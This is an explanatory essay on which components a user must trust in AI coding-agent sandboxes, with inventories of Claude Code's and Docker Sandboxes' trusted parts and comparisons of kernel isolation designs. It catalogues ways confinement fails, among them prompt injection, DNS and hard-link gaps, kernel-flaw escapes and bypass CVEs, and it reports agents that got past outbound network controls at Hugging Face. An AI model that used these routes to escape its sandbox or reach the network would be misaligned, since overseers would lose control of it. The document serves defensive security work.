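# Which components a user must trust in an AI agent sandbox, and why their provenance matters

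## What an agent sandbox is and what it means to trust a part of it

An AI agent sandbox is an environment that limits what an AI agent's commands can read, change and contact on a computer. The agent consists of a language model, which produces text, and the software around the model, which turns that text into commands, file edits and network requests. Developers often call this software the harness, but here it is called the "agent program".

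Suppose a developer asks a coding agent on her laptop to fix a bug. The agent edits two files and then runs the project's tests. The test command starts an interpreter, which runs a test framework, libraries that strangers wrote, and perhaps a script that downloads a missing package. Without a sandbox, all of this code runs with the developer's own permissions, though the tests need almost none of them. Any of it can read her SSH keys (the files she uses to log in to other machines) and send them to any server.

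Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox for this situation in Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code normally asks for the user's approval before most commands, and people who click "approve" all day may stop reading what they approve. The sandbox replaces most of these prompts with fixed limits, and it cut them by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. Commands may write in the project's directory, and they reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays their traffic and checks each destination. The limits also cover every program that a command starts, which makes them useful for a test run. Anthropic says both limits are necessary because a stolen key can leave the laptop if the network is open, and a hostile command can escape the sandbox and gain network access if the file system is open.

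A statement of such limits is a policy, and small differences in its wording matter. Anthropic words the file rule in two ways. In one version, the agent can only access or modify specific directories. In the other, the sandbox blocks changes to files outside the working directory. A test script could read a key in the developer's home directory under the second rule but not the first, and then only the network rule would stop the script from sending the key off the laptop.

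Anthropic concludes that even a successful attack on the model stays "fully isolated", but this is true only if the operating system, the program that sets up the restrictions, the proxy and the list of approved servers all work as intended.

### Why the agent counts as an adversary

Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, designs a sandbox for coding agents on the assumption that the agent is hostile, for whatever reason, and has full control of everything inside the sandbox. The agent might have made a bad mistake, followed instructions that somebody planted in a web page or file it read (an attack called prompt injection), or chosen a harmful route to its goal without outside prompting. An example of the last case is the break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. In Prasakis's account, OpenAI's agents got past the controls on outgoing traffic and reached the internet, and he mentions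 no outside attacker. The components that failed were the ones that should have confined the agents' network access.

The assumption is much older than language models. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported to the US Air Force on letting people with different security clearances share computers. He worried about malicious users who already had legitimate access and could write and run their own programs, whereas earlier defences had mostly aimed to keep outsiders out. Commercial designers had assumed a benign environment, so their controls contained accidents and errors but did little against deliberate attacks. A coding agent is in much the same position as the users Anderson worried about, because it has legitimate access and its job is to write and run programs.

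A limit that withstands a deliberate attack will also stop the same action when it happens by mistake, but controls designed only to prevent mistakes may fail against an attack. Most damage from agents may well be accidental, and simpler controls might prevent it, but the user cannot tell in advance which kind of failure is coming. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) notes that many systems of its day had features that prevented mistakes, and says it is wrong to claim that such systems provide any security. An instruction telling the model to leave the SSH keys alone is a feature of this kind.

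The strict assumption has a drawback, since people switch off a sandbox that gets in the way of their work. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of the 68 people who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. He recruited these users largely through his own networks and treats the result as anecdotal.

### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

If the agent may try anything, some other component has to check what it tries. The classic description of that component is the reference monitor, which Anderson set out in the same report. It checks every attempt by a subject (a user or a running program) to use an object (a file, a device, another program) against a list of what that subject may do. The permissions form a matrix with a row for each subject, a column for each object, and entries such as "read" or "write" in the cells. The textbook chapter *Access Control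 Fundamentals* applies this to operating systems, where the subjects are users or processes, the objects are files or network sockets, and the attempts are system calls, which are a program's requests for services from the operating system. On the developer's laptop, the test command would have a row. Its cell for the project directory would hold "read" and "write", and its cell for her SSH key would be empty if the policy denies it access to the key.

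Anderson made three demands on the mechanism that does the checking:

- It must be tamper-proof, since a program that can alter the check can also remove it.
- The system must always invoke it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely. Otherwise nobody can know that the check works correctly in all cases.

Under the second demand, the system must always invoke the check. Anderson reasoned that if the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs belong to the security apparatus and must meet the other two demands themselves. He applied this to a Honeywell computer, the HIS 635, and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but for input and output the program had to call on the operating system, most of which ran with that memory check switched off. The system therefore failed the second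 demand unless GCOS III counted as part of the checking mechanism. In that case, the mechanism contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had repeatedly broken into it, which showed that it could be tampered with. By the same reasoning, if an agent sandbox lets a few commands run outside it because they fail inside, the policy depends on those commands too.

Saltzer and Schroeder give the best reason for keeping the mechanism small. Flaws in protection do not show up in normal use, because normal use does not include attempts at forbidden access, so the developer's tests will pass even in a broken sandbox. Finding the flaws takes something like line-by-line inspection, which people can only do with a small and simple design. Hired attackers may find a flaw, but if they fail, in Anderson's view, the security of the system remains unknown.

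Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of "complete mediation" also requires the check to run during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, as well as ordinary operation. A sandbox that enforces its rules during a test run but restarts without them after a crash violates this principle.

Few real systems have a checking mechanism as small as Anderson wanted, and the US Department of Defense needed a way to assess the others too. Its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book, appeared in August 1983. The department adopted it as a standard, with a few changes, in December 1985, according to the National Computer Security Center's *The Rainbow Books*. In the Orange Book, the trusted computing base, or TCB, is whatever does the reference monitor's job, whether that is a compact kernel or an entire operating system. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey,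 2007) gives the standard definition: "The totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system, including hardware, firmware, and software", which together enforce a security policy. The boundary is drawn so that everything outside the TCB can misbehave without breaking the protection.

For judging an agent sandbox, it is more practical to define the TCB as the set of components that could break a stated security policy if they failed or were malicious. This definition is somewhat wider than the 1980s wording because it includes parts that were not designed for protection, such as the program that installs updates. Under this definition, the TCB also depends on the policy. The proxy is in the TCB if the policy allows traffic only to one package server, but it may well be outside the TCB if the policy only forbids changes to files outside the project and the proxy has no access to those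 files.

Even a flawless TCB enforces only the rules it is given. The Orange Book notes that correct enforcement also depends on administrators entering the right parameters. For the developer, those parameters include the allowlist, which names the servers, paths or commands that her policy permits.

### Trusted is not the same as trustworthy

In this vocabulary, "trusted" means only that someone depends on a component. The developer trusts her laptop's kernel, the core of its operating system, because her policy fails if the kernel fails, even if she doesn't think well of the kernel or know that it exists. "Trustworthy" means that there are reasons to rely on the component, such as careful review, thorough tests, a known builder, or a history of prompt repairs. The distinction matters because trust can exceed the evidence for it. Shirey defines trust as a feeling of certainty, "sometimes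 based on inconclusive evidence". A trusted component therefore needs to be examined to see whether it is trustworthy.

Shirey sorts components into three classes. Trusted components enforce the security policy on others. "Benign" components don't enforce the policy, but they hold sensitive permissions, and the system's owner assumes that any violation they commit would be accidental. Untrusted components have an unknown or suspicious origin, and the owner must treat them as deliberately malicious. An agent sandbox treats the agent and the project code it runs as untrusted.

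The benign class is harder to justify today. A backup tool that runs outside the sandbox with the developer's full rights seems to fit this class if we assume it can fail only by accident, but that assumption holds only while no attacker controls the tool or its supplier. Once we account for malice as well as accidents, such a component belongs in the TCB of any policy it can break.

### Where the boundary can lie

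Saltzer and Schroeder used the word "confinement" for letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release the data. Today's sandboxes attempt confinement with four kinds of boundary, which differ in what separates the agent's commands from the kernel of the host, the machine the user wants to protect.

In a *shared-kernel sandbox* the commands use the host's own kernel, and that kernel applies extra restrictions to them. Linux has several features for this:

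- A *namespace* gives a process its own view of some resource, for example the file tree, the list of running processes or the network interfaces.
- *Seccomp* filters the system calls that a process may make.
- *Landlock* lets a program without administrator rights restrict its own later access to files and, in newer versions, to some network operations.

*Bubblewrap* is a small tool that sets up namespaces and starts a command inside them, while the kernel enforces the isolation. The corresponding macOS feature is *Seatbelt*, through which the kernel restricts a process to the operations its profile permits. Claude Code's sandbox uses bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. Ordinary containers, such as Docker's on Linux, are also shared-kernel sandboxes.

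A *user-space kernel* is a program that handles the commands' system calls itself, so that fewer of them reach the host kernel. Google's gVisor, the usual example, runs as an ordinary process and reimplements much of what Linux does.

A *virtual machine* gives the commands their own complete kernel, running on simulated hardware. The virtual machine monitor simulates that hardware, and hostile code has to get through it to reach the host. A *microVM*, such as one that Amazon's Firecracker runs, is a small virtual machine with few simulated devices. The choice between a virtual machine and a shared kernel is an old one. Anderson compared the "shared operating system" with the "shared machine", and gave IBM's VM/370 as an example of a shared machine.

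A *language runtime*, such as the Java virtual machine or a WebAssembly runtime, executes the code and enforces the sandbox boundary itself, so the code can do only what the runtime allows. This works well for short pieces of code in a supported language but poorly for the developer's test run, because the tests start shells, compilers and other ordinary programs.

It seems right to be cautious about ranking the four, because changing the boundary changes which components must be trusted, and a different list is not necessarily a better one. One argument for separate kernels comes from Saltzer and Schroeder, who wanted users to share as little mechanism as possible because every shared mechanism is a possible path from one user to another. Prasakis accepts that containers isolate less well than microVMs, but declines to say the same of Seatbelt because the comparison depends on the threat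 and would need its own study.

### Why the supplier matters as well as the design

A component's provenance is the record of who wrote it, what source and process were used to build it, and how it reached the user. Even if the component's design is correct and its published source code has no faults, the file on the developer's laptop may contain something else.

The famous argument for this is Thompson's lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed that a compiler (the program that turns source code into a runnable file) can add a hidden entrance, or trap door, to a program whose source contains none. The alteration can survive even when somebody rebuilds the compiler from clean source. He concluded that checking source code, however thoroughly, cannot protect a user from untrusted code, and that trusting the people who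 wrote the software may matter more than trusting any statement about it. Thompson credits the idea to an Air Force critique of Multics, an earlier operating system, and Anderson had asked in 1972 that the makers of security software either certify their compilers free of trap doors or have the output checked independently.

Reviewing source code gives evidence only about the source. Somebody still has to show that the running file came from it, which is the purpose of signatures and build records. This narrower conclusion is more useful than Thompson's moral that you can't trust code you did not totally create yourself, which, taken literally, would rule out every sandbox. One annotator of Thompson's lecture describes a countermeasure to the compiler problem in a doctoral dissertation.

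Anderson also saw a problem with maintenance. Nearly all manufacturers maintained and improved the software they supplied, so customers could not guarantee that nobody had inserted a trap door. He proposed having security-cleared staff write the few critical modules in a secure environment. The developer with the laptop has no such staff, so she runs a kernel, a sandbox tool and a proxy that other people built, and an update may replace any of them before her next test run.

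## Listing every component a sandbox policy depends on

The developer with the laptop can examine a component only if she knows it is there, so she needs a list. She can make one by starting from what she wants the sandbox to guarantee, then following a command through the system from the model's output to the command's last effect. This is safer than copying a list from the vendor's product description, which may cover the main parts but omit a small program or library that the limits also depend on.

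### Splitting the policy into promises

"The sandbox is secure" is too vague to test a component against. Prasakis separates two boundaries. One faces the host and protects its files and running programs. The other faces the network, where it has to keep data from leaving the sandbox and also keep the agent from attacking other people's machines. Secrets deserve a promise of their own, because a stolen key opens much more than the file that contained it. The developer's policy then consists of four promises:

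- *Host files*: the agent's commands change nothing on the laptop outside the project.
- *Project data*: they send the project's contents only to servers she has approved.
- *Secrets*: they cannot read her SSH key or her access tokens.
- *Outsiders*: they cannot connect to anybody else's machines, apart from the approved servers.

The exact wording of these promises matters too. A coding agent has to send parts of the project to the company that runs its model, so the second promise is false unless that company is on the approved list. The third promise covers reading a key but not using it. Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs coding agents in microVMs, forwards the host's SSH agent (a program that holds keys and signs with them on request) into the sandbox by default, according to Docker's *Isolation layers*. The private keys stay on the host, but any process in the sandbox can ask for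 a signature. To rule that out, the developer has to write "read or use" in the third promise.

### The procedure

1. Check that each promise holds when every component works as documented.
2. Take a command that touches both files and the network, such as a test run that downloads a missing package. Write down every program, file and service that handles it.
3. For each of them, note who supplies it and what it has permission to do.
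4. Ask whether its misbehaviour alone could break each promise.
5. Repeat this for the agent's other actions, such as file edits and web requests, which may take a different route.

Claude Code fails the first step for secrets under its default settings. Anthropic says that sandboxed commands can read almost the whole computer by default, including credential files, and that the product has no built-in list of credentials to block. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* also says that commands inherit the environment variables of the program that starts them. Developers often keep tokens in those variables. The secrets promise therefore fails even if every component works as documented. The developer has to add rules denying access to her keys and tokens before it is useful to ask which components it depends on.

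### The test, stated formally

Step 4 can be made exact. Every component has a specification, which is the set of behaviours that count as working properly. A run of the system combines one behaviour from each component, and a promise P divides the possible runs into those that keep it and those that break it. Then:

*A component c belongs to TCB(P) if and only if some run breaks P while every component other than c meets its specification.*

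The sandbox has to work whatever the agent's commands do, so their specification allows every behaviour. If P passes the first step of the procedure, no behaviour of the commands alone can break it, and they stay outside TCB(P). If P fails that step, the definition puts every component in the TCB, which is a sign that the design does not enforce P at all.

What a component can do depends on where it runs. A program that runs under the developer's account, outside the sandbox, has all her permissions, so a malicious one can break all four promises. Inside the sandbox, the same program can do no more than the hostile commands running alongside it. Strictly, the list should also include her web browser, her text editor, and the laptop's processor and firmware. These are the same whichever sandbox she picks, so one line for "everything else that runs as me" is enough.

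Each promise has its own trusted computing base (TCB). For two promises P and Q, TCB(P and Q) is the union of TCB(P) and TCB(Q), because a run breaks the combination exactly when it breaks at least one of them. Adding a promise to a policy can therefore lengthen the list of trusted components but never shorten it. A separate list for each promise is still useful, because the combined list does not show which promises the user loses when a particular component fails.

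### When two barriers guard the same thing

The test misses some dependencies. Suppose the developer mainly wants to keep her SSH key from leaving the laptop. A read rule denies commands access to the key, and the proxy blocks servers she has not approved. Either one protects the key if the other fails, because a command would have to both read the key and send it out. Neither is therefore in the TCB for this goal, but the key can leak if both fail.

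She should list them as a pair. More generally, a set of components is a failure set for P if some run breaks P while everything outside the set meets its specification. The set is minimal if no smaller part of it is also a failure set. Reliability engineers call minimal failure sets "minimal cut sets". The TCB consists of the components that each form a minimal failure set alone, and the pairs are the minimal failure sets with two members. Pairs are easy to neglect because work carries on normally after one barrier fails, even though P then depends entirely on the other.

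Many pairs of barriers that seem independent are not. In Claude Code on Linux, the file limit and the network limit both depend on the same wrapper and the same kernel, so a failure in either component can still break the promise. One barrier may also protect the other. Anthropic argued for having both limits because a command with open access to files could gain network access. The limit on writing files is therefore a single point of failure even for a promise about the network.

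### Claude Code's sandboxed shell on Linux

The test run begins as text from the model. Claude Code, the agent program, reads that text and applies its permission rules and sandbox settings. It builds its sandbox on sandbox-runtime, an open-source wrapper that turns the settings into operating-system restrictions and starts the command under them. On Linux, the wrapper starts the command through bubblewrap, in a network namespace with no outside connection. An optional seccomp filter blocks Unix domain sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate.

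The tests then start, and the kernel handles their system calls. When the tests try to download the missing package, a general-purpose relay program called socat helps carry the request to a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the server's name against the allowlist, looks up the server's address and connects.

The table follows Anthropic's documentation as of October 2026. It applies when the developer has switched the sandbox on, denied access to her keys and tokens, and turned off the setting that lets Claude Code retry a failed command outside the sandbox. Where a fault would do less damage than malice, the last column describes the effects of each.

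| Component | Supplier | Privilege | Promises resting on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (agent program) | Anthropic | Developer's full rights, outside the sandbox | All four |
| Settings files | Developer, administrator or the project's repository | None of their own, but Claude Code applies them | All four |
| sandbox-runtime (wrapper) | Anthropic, open source | Developer's rights | All four |
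| bubblewrap | Open-source project, through the Linux distribution | Developer's rights, plus permission to create namespaces | All four |
| Seccomp filter (optional) | Anthropic, through the npm package registry | Restricts the command's system calls | Any promise that a local service could break |
| socat | Open-source project, through the Linux distribution | Developer's rights for any part outside the sandbox | All four if malicious and outside; none for a part inside |
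| Filtering proxy | Anthropic, built into the wrapper | Developer's rights, outside the sandbox | All four if malicious; project data and outsiders if faulty |
| Name resolution | Operating system and the operator of the DNS server | Supplies the address for an approved name | Project data and outsiders |
| Linux kernel | Kernel developers and the distribution | Full control of the laptop | All four |
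| Hooks, local MCP servers and helper commands | Various authors | Developer's full rights, outside the sandbox | All four |

"All four" appears so often because most of these programs run under the developer's own account. If she worries only about honest mistakes, the entries differ more, and the proxy's faults no longer threaten her files. A mistake in the wrapper can still be serious. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes an early version of sandbox-runtime in which the network limit did not work properly if the policy allowed no domains.

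The seccomp filter's entry depends on what else runs on the laptop. The Docker daemon, for example, accepts requests through a Unix socket, and Anthropic says that access to that socket effectively gives access to the host. This is true even when the daemon works correctly, because it is designed to carry out such requests. If the developer leaves out the filter, she has to check which services a command can reach.

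The last row of the table comes from step 5 of the procedure. Anthropic's sandbox covers only shell commands. Hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain moments) and local MCP servers (programs that give the agent extra tools) run outside it with full access. Claude's built-in file and web tools also run outside it, so a rule that stops a sandboxed command from reading the SSH key does not stop the built-in Read tool, which Claude Code controls with separate permission rules. The secrets promise above covers only "commands". If the developer extends it to everything the agent does, the operating system does not enforce it for the Read tool, and the developer relies on the agent program's own checks.

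If she had left the retry setting on, the list would also include a supervisor, the component that decides at run time whether a request may go ahead. In manual mode the supervisor is the developer, who sees a prompt. In auto mode it is a second model that classifies the command, so a language model becomes part of the TCB for all four promises. She can shorten the list by running the whole Claude Code process inside a container or virtual machine, as Anthropic suggests, which puts the agent program inside the boundary along with everything it starts.

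### Docker Sandboxes

Docker Sandboxes uses that second arrangement. The agent program runs with administrator rights inside the microVM, which Docker treats as the boundary. Its *Isolation layers* lists five: the hypervisor, the network, the Docker Engine, the workspace and the credential proxy.

The developer starts the agent with the `sbx` command, which works with a background service on her laptop. The service prepares a virtual machine from a kit, a package that describes the agent and how to install it. The tests run on the virtual machine's own kernel, and if they need containers, a private Docker Engine inside the machine creates them. The virtual machine accesses the project's files through a shared folder, the workspace mount. All outgoing TCP traffic, including web traffic, passes through a proxy on the host. According to Docker's *Architecture*, the agent holds only a placeholder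 for each secret. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real credential after the request leaves the virtual machine and the network policy allows its destination.

The following table describes the local product as of November 2026.

| Component | Supplier | Privilege | Promises resting on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| sbx and its background service | Docker | Developer's rights on the host | All four |
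| Virtual machine monitor and its libraries | Docker and the libraries' authors | Host process, which AppArmor may confine on Linux | All four |
| Host kernel and its virtualization support | Linux distribution, Apple or Microsoft | Full control of the laptop | All four |
| Guest kernel | Docker | Full control inside the virtual machine | None |
| Inner Docker Engine | Docker | Full control inside the virtual machine | None |
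| Workspace mount | Docker's file-sharing code, in a mode the developer picks | Reads the project on the host, and in direct mode writes to it | Host files and secrets |
| Host-side proxy and name resolver | Docker | Use of the host's network and stored credentials | Project data, secrets and outsiders |
| Kits | Docker for built-in agents, other publishers otherwise | Administrator rights inside the virtual machine, plus any permissions granted | Only those that the granted permissions affect |
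| Shared skills store | Developer, and any sandbox with write access | Host folder that several sandboxes mount | Project data, if sandboxes can write to it |
| Local MCP servers | Various authors | Host process, outside the virtual machine | All four |

The guest kernel and the inner Docker Engine are both marked "None", though one of them is on Docker's list of layers. The agent already has full control inside the virtual machine, so a malicious version of either gains nothing that the agent lacks. The inner engine is still useful, because without it developers might give the agent access to the host's Docker daemon, and the policy would then depend on that daemon too. In clone mode, Docker mounts the project read-only and gives the agent a private copy to work on. The guest kernel's entry assumes that something outside the virtual machine enforces the read-only rule, since an agent in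 control of the kernel could otherwise remove it. Docker says that the agent cannot change the host's repository even with full root access, which implies that this assumption holds.

AppArmor, a Linux feature that limits what a program may do, can add a second layer of protection behind the virtual machine monitor. Docker's Linux package includes an AppArmor profile for the process that runs the virtual machine. If hostile code broke out into that process, the profile could still keep it from the developer's other files. This layer blocks only what the profile forbids, and only on hosts that have AppArmor. AUR's *docker-sbx* (2026), a community package for Arch Linux, lists AppArmor as optional but recommended.

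According to Docker's release notes (2026), since version 0.51.0 in November 2026 the name of a built-in agent such as Claude or Codex refers to a published kit tagged "latest". A default run therefore uses a kit even if the developer never chose one. A kit's install commands run as root, but only inside the virtual machine, where the agent is already assumed to be hostile. The permissions the developer grants the kit, such as permission to open a port on the host, need more attention.

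The skills store holds instructions and scripts that agents in different sandboxes can share. If agents in two sandboxes can write to it, one under a strict network policy could leave project data there for one under a loose policy. The promise about project data in the strict sandbox then also depends on the loose sandbox's policy. Docker says this kind of sharing puts the participating sandboxes in the same trust boundary.

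Docker's documentation contradicts itself on whether sandboxes can write to the skills store by default. The text says the store is mounted read-only, but a caption on the same page says read-write. Two other descriptions are out of date. *Isolation layers* says that sandboxed processes can write text to the host's clipboard, but since version 0.51.0 the developer has to opt in. It also describes a Git connection through a port on the laptop, which version 0.54.0 replaced by default with a socket restricted to the developer's account. An inventory therefore needs a version number, and it is better to inspect the running sandbox where possible. The JSON output of Docker's `sbx inspect` command now lists the host folders that a sandbox mounts, including the skills store.

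### What inventories tend to miss

Relay programs are easy to overlook because they don't set or check any rules. Claude Code's sandbox uses one called socat, which comes from the Linux distribution, so a review of Anthropic's code would not cover it. How much socat matters depends on whether it runs inside or outside the sandbox. Any component outside has the developer's permissions, while one inside adds nothing to what a hostile command can already do.

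The libraries inside a hypervisor are even less visible. In a post, Docker describes its virtual machine monitor as custom and "not Firecracker". aptpeek's *docker-sbx (0.28.3-1~ubuntu.26.04~resolute)*, a listing of the files in one Linux release, includes libkrun, an open-source library for running virtual machines, and a program from the nerdbox project. On pkg.go.dev, a site that documents Go packages, nerdbox's developers credit libkrun and the wider family of Rust virtual machine software. The release notes in *docker/sbx-releases v0.30.0-rc1* mention gVisor code for networking and name resolution.

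In May 2026 the volunteer who maintains the AUR package reported that a library called libsailor had replaced libkrun. He also says that no source code for docker-sbx is available, so an outsider cannot easily tell how much of libkrun remains. If somebody finds a flaw in libkrun, the developer needs to know whether her version contains the affected code, and she cannot learn that from the word "custom".

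A sandbox policy depends on name resolution because an allowlist contains names, while connections go to numerical addresses. Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's wrapper, points out that the host's DNS settings can still apply to a proxy that runs outside the sandbox. A malicious DNS server could give the wrong address for an approved name, and the proxy would connect the command to an unapproved machine. Encryption does not remove this dependency, because the proxy does not decrypt traffic by default. The program in the sandbox has to check the server's certificate, and a malicious program can skip the check. Anthropic's proxy now refuses names that lead only to local addresses, such as the laptop's own, but before version 2.1.284 it connected to whatever address an allowed name produced.

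Docker had a gap in the same place. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, covers versions of Docker Sandboxes that applied the allowlist to web traffic but not to name lookups. A lookup sends a message outside the sandbox, so the promise about project data depended on a resolver that did not enforce the policy. Docker now says its resolver enforces the policy.

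In another flaw, Docker blocked ICMP, the protocol behind the `ping` command, when it created a sandbox's network, but not when its background service rebuilt the network from disk after a restart (OSV, *CVE-2026-12539*, 2026). The code that restores a sandbox therefore belongs on the list along with the code that creates it, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation would suggest.

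Shared folders are perhaps the most important omission, because they can let a sandboxed agent affect the host even when every component works correctly. In direct mode, the agent in a Docker sandbox edits the developer's real project files, some of which later run on the host. Git runs hooks when she commits, an editor may run tasks when she opens the project, and a build runs whatever the build files contain. Docker advises users to review changed files before using them, as they would a contribution from an untrusted stranger. Git hooks need a separate check because `git diff` does not show them. Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to Git hooks and some editor settings, but a coding agent usually needs to edit build files, so the risk from those files remains.

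Access rules for shared folders also go by path, and a file can have several paths. A hard link is a second name for the same file. If the project already contains a hard link to a file elsewhere on the laptop, an agent with a direct mount can read and change that file through the project. In clone mode the agent can't change the file but can still read it, along with untracked files such as `.env`, where developers often keep passwords. The agent's edits then reach the laptop only when the developer fetches and merges them. In either mode, her review is the last check before the agent's code runs with her full rights, so it belongs in the TCB of all four promises.

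## The kernel and the hypervisor

Both inventories list the host kernel with all four promises beside it, as would one for gVisor. A malicious host kernel can defeat any sandbox that runs on it, unless special hardware protects a virtual machine from its host. The danger from kernel flaws varies by design, because each design exposes a different amount of the kernel to hostile code and puts different software between that code and the kernel. To see the differences, suppose the developer's test run makes a system call to open `config.json`, a file in the project directory.

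### Opening a file in a shared-kernel sandbox

The test program makes the system call, and the processor switches from the program's code to the kernel's. On Linux, the host kernel then does roughly the following:

1. It runs the seccomp filter, if the sandbox installed one. The filter sees which call the program made and the numbers it passed, but it cannot read the path. It could forbid opening files altogether, but it cannot tell the project from the SSH key.
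2. It looks up the path in the program's mount namespace, which is its private view of the file tree. If the sandbox left the SSH key out of that view, no path leads to it.
3. It checks the file's ordinary permissions and any Landlock rules that apply to the program.
4. It opens the file through the file system's own code and returns a file descriptor, a number that the program uses for later reads and writes.

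On macOS the steps differ, but the host kernel still receives the call and checks it against the Seatbelt profile.

The code for these steps has to be correct, and so does a great deal of other kernel code, because a hostile command can make any call the filter permits, with any arguments, without ever opening a file. A serious flaw in the code behind one of those calls may give the command control of the kernel, which would let it bypass all the checks above.

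A tighter system call filter exposes less kernel code, but it must still allow the calls that ordinary software needs. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) cites a count in which a trivial Linux program needed 15 different system calls and a typical Ubuntu installation needed 224. The developer's tests start compilers and package managers, so their needs are closer to those of the Ubuntu installation.

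The danger depends partly on how many flaws the kernel has. Depthfirst, a security company, counted 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published in 2026 by October and concluded that containers are no longer a security boundary, according to Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries*. The count overstates the danger because a sandboxed command can't reach some of these flaws. For example, one described in the article requires network administration rights. But *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) argues that standard containers are too weak for agent-generated code because a single kernel flaw is enough for an escape.

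### The same call under gVisor

gVisor's user-space kernel, called the Sentry, is written in Go, a language that prevents most of the memory errors common in C. By default, gVisor uses seccomp to catch the test program's call and hand it to the Sentry, so the call itself never runs in the host kernel.

The Sentry looks up the path in its own copy of the file tree. If the file exists only inside the sandbox, such as an entry in `/proc`, the Sentry handles the request itself. `config.json` is on the host's disk, so the Sentry sends a request to the Gofer, a helper process with slightly more privilege. The Gofer opens the file through the host kernel and passes back a descriptor, which the Sentry uses directly. In a mode called directfs, the Sentry can open files itself, so users may want to check which mode a product uses.

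The host kernel still opens the file, but gVisor's code composes the request, so the hostile command cannot choose the exact arguments. If the command exploits a flaw in the Sentry and takes it over, the host kernel still confines the command with a seccomp filter, an isolated view of the host's files and very few privileges. The command then needs a second flaw, in the host kernel, and the two flaws form a pair in the previous section's sense. gVisor's developers stress that the Sentry and the host kernel share no code, so the same mistake is unlikely to be in both.

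The Sentry has its own network stack, which turns the test program's connection into packets and writes them to a virtual network device. In host networking mode, the Sentry can create sockets on the host instead, which exposes more of the host's network code. Rules about where traffic can go should be enforced outside the Sentry, because an attacker who controls the Sentry also controls its packets.

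gVisor adds some less obvious components to the list as well. Its set-up code needs administrator rights to prepare the network, and drops them before any untrusted code runs. The software that launches containers also matters, because a compromised launcher could start one without gVisor. A user can check this by running `dmesg`, which prints the kernel's log. Inside gVisor the log is a fake one with joke entries such as "Digging up root".

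The extra kernel adds overhead. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents at a healthcare company, where gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a connection and made sequential file reads about 20 to 40% slower. Those agents spent most of their time waiting for a model, but a large test suite that reads thousands of files could slow down more.

### The same call in a microVM

In a microVM, the guest kernel does the work that the host kernel did in the shared-kernel case. It looks up the path, checks permissions and runs the file system's code. If the disk data it needs is already in the guest's memory, the call ends there. Otherwise the request continues:

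1. The guest kernel's disk driver writes a request into memory that the host can read, and signals that it is waiting.
2. The signal makes the processor leave the guest and pass control to KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines.
3. The virtual machine monitor, such as Firecracker, checks the request and reads the data from a host file that serves as the guest's disk.
4. The monitor puts the data into the guest's memory and tells the guest that it has finished.

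KVM and the monitor together make up the hypervisor here. Even a guest kernel full of flaws doesn't endanger the host, as long as KVM, the monitor's simulation of the disk and other devices, and any host-kernel code the monitor uses are correct, and the processor keeps guest and host apart.

Agache and colleagues gave Firecracker's guests a simulated disk instead of shared folders, because file systems are large and complex and a disk exposes much less of the host kernel. But a coding agent on a laptop usually needs the developer's real files. Fedora Magazine's *Sandbox AI coding agents with microVMs on Fedora Linux* describes running Claude Code in a microVM with the project folder mounted, and Docker Sandboxes does the same in direct mode. When the agent opens `config.json`, the guest sends a request to file-sharing code on the host, which opens the real file, much as the Gofer does. Anthropic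 warns that the file-sharing code must resolve symbolic links (files that point to other paths) before checking whether a path is allowed, or a link inside the shared folder can lead out of it.

### What each design removes and adds

| Design | Host-kernel code it puts out of direct reach | Code it adds | Host-kernel code that hostile input can still affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared kernel | Only what the filter blocks | Little beyond the wrapper and its rules | Everything behind the permitted calls |
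| gVisor | The whole system-call interface | Sentry, its network stack, Gofer, privileged set-up code | Call interception, the Sentry's and Gofer's own calls, packet handling |
| MicroVM | The whole system-call interface | Monitor, simulated devices, KVM, any file sharing | KVM and the code behind the monitor's disk and network requests |

The last column shows why hardware virtualization should not be treated as safe in itself. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, some device simulation runs inside the host kernel for speed and can be more complex than a simple system call, while the part outside the kernel often runs unsandboxed. gVisor's developers promote an alternative to virtual machines, but elsewhere they call virtual machines the "gold standard" of isolation and object mainly to their overhead.

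Agache and colleagues give a reason to expect fewer flaws to be reachable from inside a virtual machine. They cite research that found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used code, and say that in their experience the virtual machine monitor mostly uses that code. A hostile command has less choice of kernel calls inside a virtual machine than in a shared-kernel sandbox, where it can pick the most obscure one available. However, Amazon's claim about which code the monitor uses is based on impression, not measurement.

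None of the three designs deals with side channels, in which one program infers another's secrets from effects, such as timing, in the hardware they share. gVisor leaves these to the host. Firecracker's developers publish host settings for production use, including turning off the feature that lets two threads share a processor core. Side channels matter most on servers that run strangers' code side by side, but hostile code on a laptop also shares a processor with the developer's own programs.

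### Are Landlock and seccomp independent of the container?

OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, uses Landlock and seccomp together with a container. NVIDIA's *Which AI agent sandbox enforces kernel-level isolation instead of just container-level?* (2026) states that these two features are independent of the container layer and that container escape techniques cannot bypass them.

Landlock helps with one kind of failure because its rules belong to a process and not to its container. If a mistake in the container's settings exposes a folder on the host, or a process gets out of its namespaces, the rules still apply and the process cannot remove them.

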